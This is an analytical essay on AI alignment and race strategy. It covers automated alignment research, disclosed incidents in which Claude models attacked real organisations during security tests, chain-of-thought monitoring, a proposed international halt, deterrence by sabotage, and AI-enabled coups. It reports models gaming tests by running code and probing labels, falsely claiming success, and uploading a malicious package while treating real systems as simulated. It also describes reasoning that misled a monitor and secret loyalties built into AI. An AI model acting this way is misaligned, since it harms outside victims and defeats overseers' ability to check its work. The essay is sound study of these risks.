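Hubinger found the models of late 2025 "pretty well aligned". This gives him little comfort, because people could still check those models' work directly. He worries most about the kind of training in Aschenbrenner's business example, where a model does better in the long run by acquiring money and power. In early 2024 he put the chance that this would become a catastrophic problem at 20–25%, and almost two years later he thought labs had still done little of this training. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team and now works at Anthropic,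 told Transformer for its article *No, alignment isn't solved* that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman.

### Automated researchers in 2026

*Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes how Anthropic tested automated alignment research, starting with the weak-to-strong problem. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning known methods on a pair of small models and recovered 23% of the performance gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

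Their best method also recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding, tasks that the agents hadn't worked on. But Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that when they tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's production systems, the gain was only half a point, which was within the range of noise. The agents also cheated. Some ran the code whose correctness they had to predict. Others worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and seeing whether the score went up. The researchers hadn't foreseen these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

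Anthropic reported a broader experiment in August. Claude tried to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery, and closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on a version of the more capable Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet found a method that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

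This is good evidence that a weaker AI can help align a stronger one, at least when someone can measure the result. According to the full paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the researchers chose these failures partly because public benchmarks already existed for many of them. Overseeing a system smarter than its judges is harder, and there is no such benchmark for it. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

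Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that mistakes on these harder tasks could be disastrous even if no AI tried to sabotage the research. They focus on the final judgement that a new model is safe, which combines many pieces of evidence that may share the same errors. Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous model one time in ten. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it only one time in a thousand. If a single blind spot causes all the errors, all three will miss it one time in ten, as often as a single test would.

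Human research has this weakness too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be worse when copies of one model do the work. Training on human approval also removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Bowkis and colleagues note that when given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reports success in 29% of samples. Reviewers can catch most such behaviour today because the tasks are easy to check. But even an automated researcher with no hidden aims could convince its developers that a dangerous successor was safe, so the reply to Yudkowsky and Soares works only if the AI is reliable as well as obedient.

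### Claude's intrusions into real systems

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. It found a fourth case in August. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner's faulty setup had left them connected.

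Anthropic at first believed that the models had attacked real targets because they mistook the targets for part of the simulation. In September, it published a fuller assessment and partly withdrew that explanation. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

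Throughout the episode, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. When researchers reran the episode from several points with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another case, Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack.

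Anthropic attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of a task. It found no hidden goals, coordination between models or attempts at concealment, so these were not the deliberate bids for power that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. The incidents still count against the reply that less capable AI will be trustworthy enough, because an AI doing research that explains away evidence to finish its task would be a poor judge of whether its successor is safe.

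According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions without the setup error, in a separate test where the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

In a simulated version of the PyPI case, the newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action roughly 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic also found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning, which supports Aschenbrenner's view that ordinary engineering can make progress. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that they were in a simulation, which was true this time, so it is hard to know how they would behave if the danger were real.

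The Mythos 5 case also weakens the hope that people can catch misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the record of the attack, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the written reasoning, though legible, made them look harmless. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%.

Reading the model's reasoning worked better in the August experiment on automated research, where a monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that the monitor had caught most of them, because such attempts still tended to show up in Opus 4.8's reasoning. Hubinger doubts that developers can rely on this in general and would prefer to train models to report their intentions honestly.

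Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, but the company had faced a choice during training much like the ones Aschenbrenner worried about. It made two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained on impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. The second was not trained on these tasks, and its training also discouraged unnecessary questions. Anthropic chose the second version, which employees found much more usable, although it did slightly worse on alignment tests. The difference in scores was within the normal variation between training runs.

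The measurements were ambiguous, as Aschenbrenner had predicted, and Anthropic chose the version it thought users would prefer. It now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake and thinks this probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. It says it won't accept this kind of compromise as it trains more powerful models.

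## Critics on whether the builder's identity changes the risk

A more careful developer might have avoided Anthropic's mistake with Mythos 5, and Aschenbrenner's case for The Project assumes that such care could decide the outcome. Some critics reply that nobody, however careful, could control a superintelligence built with today's methods. Others worry about how a national project would affect American democracy or relations with China.

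### The view that no builder is safe

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that if any group builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it everyone dies researchers warn*). In their view, it would make no difference whether the group worked for OpenAI, the Pentagon or the Chinese army.

Their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) give the reasons in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Engineers train a model by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers until it behaves well, rather than by writing its goals line by line. Nobody can tell from those numbers what the model would do in a situation unlike its training. Developers haven't solved far easier problems,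 such as stopping users from tricking a model into breaking its rules. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that people couldn't recover from a failure.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), another MIRI report, rates the dangers of four possible futures. In the "light touch" future, private labs carry on much as they do now. In the last one, countries hold back each other's AI by threatening to sabotage it.

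| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher of MIRI judge the risk of losing control to be high whether private labs or the US government builds superintelligence, but they think the choice of builder affects other dangers. In their view, a national project would make it harder for terrorists to get a dangerous model but would make war and authoritarian rule more likely. They think a project could also make halting development easier, because a government that had merged the labs would have fewer developers to stop.

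### How a halt would work

MIRI wants the United States and China to lead an international agreement that would stop the development of superintelligence, perhaps for decades. Scher and colleagues drafted the text, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) goes through its fifteen articles. A council, which at first would have only the two countries as members, would make decisions unanimously and oversee a technical body with its own inspectors. The main rules are:

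- **Training:** The agreement bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, less than a tenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. Developers must report runs above 10²² operations and let inspectors monitor them.
- **Chips:** Owners must move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to a monitored site. Inspectors also track new chips, which is practical because only a few companies can make them.
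- **Research:** Governments ban work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. They check for secret work by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers.
- **Enforcement:** Members start with measures such as sanctions. As a last resort they may use cyberattacks or military strikes against a site that is developing superintelligence.
- **Withdrawal:** A country must give 12 months' notice, during which the others make sure that it doesn't keep the means to build superintelligence.

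People could go on using existing AI, and developers could still build narrow systems for purposes such as medical diagnosis.

The ban on research is needed because better algorithms would undo the limits on hardware. Scher and colleagues, like Aschenbrenner, estimate that algorithms become about three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer have to report it.

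The halt would end once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and broadly agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues suggest that a single, globally monitored project might then proceed cautiously. So the builder's identity matters in their plan too, but only after the research is done.

Aschenbrenner doesn't think a treaty would hold. In "The Free World Must Prevail", he argues that governments worried enough to sign one would also see how much they could gain by breaking it, and that a country could race to superintelligence before the others could respond. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger. If governments dismantled existing chips and chip factories, a country that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but Scher and colleagues chose a milder agreement so that people could keep today's AI. They also agree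 with Aschenbrenner that the United States can't safely stop alone, because they estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

More immediately, AI progress may already have made the draft outdated. The draft was meant to stop development before AI could automate much of AI research. Once AI can do that, according to the draft, governments would also have to control how people run existing models, which would require more invasive monitoring. Agents now do much of the work at Anthropic and OpenAI, so an agreement signed in 2027 might need those extra controls from the start.

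Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. That may be right, but it differs from the claim that no builder is safe. If a typical builder had a 10% chance of causing extinction, a careful one might cut it to 5% and a reckless one might raise it to 30%, so it would matter a great deal which went first. The builder's identity becomes unimportant only if nearly every attempt would fail, which the experiments and accidents of 2026 don't show.

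### How a project could create the race

Other critics think The Project would help create the race it is supposed to win. Some of them draw on the theory of "securitisation", the process by which leaders persuade people that something threatens their survival and so justifies extraordinary measures. Leaders who present AI as a threat to the nation will tend to build it faster and keep it secret, while those who present it as a threat to humanity have a reason to agree on limits with their rivals.

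The political scientist Nathan Sears studied attempts to deal with dangers to all of humanity, from the atomic bomb to the hole in the ozone layer. He found that these attempts tended to fail when the great powers put national security first. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, but it and the Soviet Union built rival arsenals instead.

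This history gives reason to doubt Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of the American lead for safety. The Manhattan Project carried on after Germany's bomb programme had failed, and during the Cold War American officials feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that didn't exist. A government that has organised itself for a race may keep racing even when it is far ahead. The critics also object to his calling The Project inevitable, because officials who believe a forecast can help make it come true. But the history doesn't prove that talk of national security caused the failures, since governments may talk that way most when they already distrust each other too much to cooperate.

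Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make a tighter argument. They accept the premises of people who want to race, including Aschenbrenner, and try to show that these same premises make racing self-defeating:

1. A race makes sense only if the first country with superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and if governments understand this and act rationally to survive.
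2. To be decisive against a nuclear power, the advantage must cancel that country's ability to retaliate.
3. A rival that sees this coming has a reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the project succeeds. It might choose a cyberattack or a limited strike, hoping that the United States wouldn't risk nuclear war in response.
4. The United States could escape this danger if its rivals didn't understand superintelligence, but then it would have nobody to race. It could try to keep the project secret, but the data centres and their electricity use would be hard to hide. Or its rivals might hold off because they expected to win, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no lead to spend on safety.
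5. The advantage also has to arrive suddenly, or rivals would have time to catch up. A sudden jump in ability is when researchers have the least time to develop ways of controlling the system.
6. If the project survives all this, a few people will command something more powerful than any army, and they could use it at home.

Aschenbrenner treats tighter security as an urgent need, but it creates a dilemma. China keeps up with the United States if it can steal the model weights, and has more reason to attack if it can't.

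The third step is the least certain. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also oppose racing, but they find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become more likely if a government could see that its rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion.

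Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China face a "trust dilemma", in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. If American officials think China is holding back with probability q, holding back earns the United States 10q on average, while racing earns 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better whenever q is above 1/9, about 11%, so even imperfect inspections could be enough to justify it.

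The result depends heavily on the low value given to winning alone. If winning alone were worth 9 instead of 2, officials would need to be more than 50% confident in China. If it were worth more than 10, they would do better to race regardless of what China did. Aschenbrenner would value an American victory at much more than 2, because he expects a country with a long lead to use it to avoid the worst dangers.

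Katzke and Futerman also assume that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project apart from ordinary AI development. That assumption was doubtful in 2024 and is weaker now, because the labs sell their most advanced models to the public and use them to build the next ones.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think rivals could prevent a bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage it. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A government that saw a rival getting close to superintelligence could secretly interfere with the project, launch a cyberattack or, if these failed, bomb the data centres. If both sides expected this, neither would gain by seeking dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors say they are describing incentives that governments already have, not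 advocating attacks.

If they are right, The Project might never reach superintelligence, however well its managers ran it. The data-centre attack described by contacts of Harris and Harris suggests that sabotage would be cheap at present, but the locked-down project that Aschenbrenner wants would be much harder to sabotage quietly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles and become dangerously unstable. Barnett and Scher see an awkward balance, because security has to be strong enough to keep models from terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see what is happening and interfere.

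### Aschenbrenner's offer and the talks of 2026

To address the danger of a race, Aschenbrenner proposes in *Situational Awareness* that the United States and its allies offer to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with other countries, including some that aren't democracies, and promise not to use it offensively against those that accept. In return, those countries would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments and accept limits on uses with military potential. His models are Atoms for Peace, the American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

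Aschenbrenner wants the United States to back its offer with force. It would lead a nonproliferation regime, enforce it if necessary, and stop Russia, North Korea, Iran and terrorist groups from using superintelligence to hold the world hostage. He would make a deal with China once the United States was clearly going to win, when Chinese leaders would have no better option.

This proposal is a serious attempt to give rivals something to gain by not racing, but the United States would be promising restraint when nobody could hold it to the promise. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could reassure a government that thinks its survival is at stake. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China would let the United States get that far without starting a war. They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence at all, and warn that American talk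 of a race could persuade it to start.

The United States and China began talking in 2026, before either had won the race to superintelligence. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements from the talks.

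Chinese officials may also be taking the danger more seriously. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay makes it more plausible that both governments could come to see AI itself as the threat, as a trust dilemma requires. Some Chinese leaders could equally conclude from it that they need to build superintelligence first.

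The incident channel resembles an early stage of MIRI's plan, in which the two countries set up secure lines between senior officials before negotiating limits. But MIRI also wants them to track chips and warn each other of major training runs at that stage, and neither government has announced either step. The two countries have shown that they can discuss the risks while competing, but their talks have not yet limited what either can build.

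### An illustration with invented numbers

The dispute between Aschenbrenner and these critics can be reduced to a simple sum. The numbers here are only an illustration. Let p be the probability that alignment is tractable, meaning that good engineering could solve it in the time available. If it is, a careful builder succeeds with probability c and a reckless one with probability r. If it isn't, both fail. The careful builder's overall chance of success is pc, the reckless builder's is pr, and carefulness is worth the difference:

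p(c − r)

Suppose c is 0.8 and r is 0.4. If p is 0.9, as an optimist might think, carefulness raises the chance of success by 36 percentage points. If p is 0.05, it raises the chance by only 2 points, and even the careful builder fails 96% of the time. This is why someone with MIRI's view would put much more effort into stopping everyone than into choosing a builder.

Suppose The Project is the careful builder and China responds by speeding up. The American lead shrinks from two years to a few months, officials cut their safety tests short, and c falls to 0.5. With p still at 0.9, carefulness is now worth 0.09 instead of 0.36. If c falls to 0.4, The Project is no safer than the reckless builder it replaced.

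The same calculation can favour Aschenbrenner. If tighter security and pooled chips lengthened the lead and raised c from 0.6 to 0.8, The Project would increase the chance of success by 18 percentage points. A halt would be meant to raise p instead. If decades of research raised p from 0.05 to 0.5, a careful builder's chance of success would rise from 4% to 40%.

### Power inside a single project

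Success in this sense means only that the builder controls the superintelligence, so the risk of concentrated power remains. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race increases this risk, because the few people in command would have to build the system quickly and in secret, with no time for the public to debate who should control it.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* in 2024. In it, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar tentatively conclude that merging competing Western projects into one would be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power. With several projects, no single group has all the most capable systems, and outsiders who dislike one developer's terms can go to another. Davidson and Hadshar are less sure how a merger would affect security or the race with China.

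In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar describe how a small group could use advanced AI to take over a country. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader. A developer could build secret loyalties into systems that the army later adopts. A few people could also keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup, hack their opponents or design weapons. A president is well placed to replace soldiers and officials with loyal AI, while a lab's chief executive is well placed to have secret loyalties built in.

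Aschenbrenner replies that private chief executives would be under fewer restraints than a constitutional government. He points out that the American armed forces could already seize power if they wanted to, and that the country doesn't prevent this by letting many companies have their own nuclear arsenals. He expects allied countries in The Project to provide a further check. He also thinks the alternative to one project is only two or three leading companies, because the rising cost of computing will shut out the rest. Scher and colleagues partly share his worry about private control, estimating that between one and ten people would control an obedient superintelligence if a private company built it under current conditions.

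This is a good reply to anyone who would leave the labs alone, but it doesn't address Forethought's argument about merging them. A lab's chief executive has no police or army and must deal with a government that has both. Two or three labs can also watch each other, and each would find it harder to capture a government that doesn't depend on any single lab. The Project would put the best AI and the armed forces under the same command, leaving fewer people outside it with the power to object. Allies might help, but only if they had real control over the system, such as the power to block its use.

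Some safeguards would be useful no matter who builds superintelligence. Davidson and his colleagues recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check it for hidden loyalties, and share access to the most powerful systems among several institutions. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, as a soldier should when given an illegal order. But a system that can refuse orders is harder to correct if its judgement is wrong, so protection against a coup could increase the risk of losing control of the AI.
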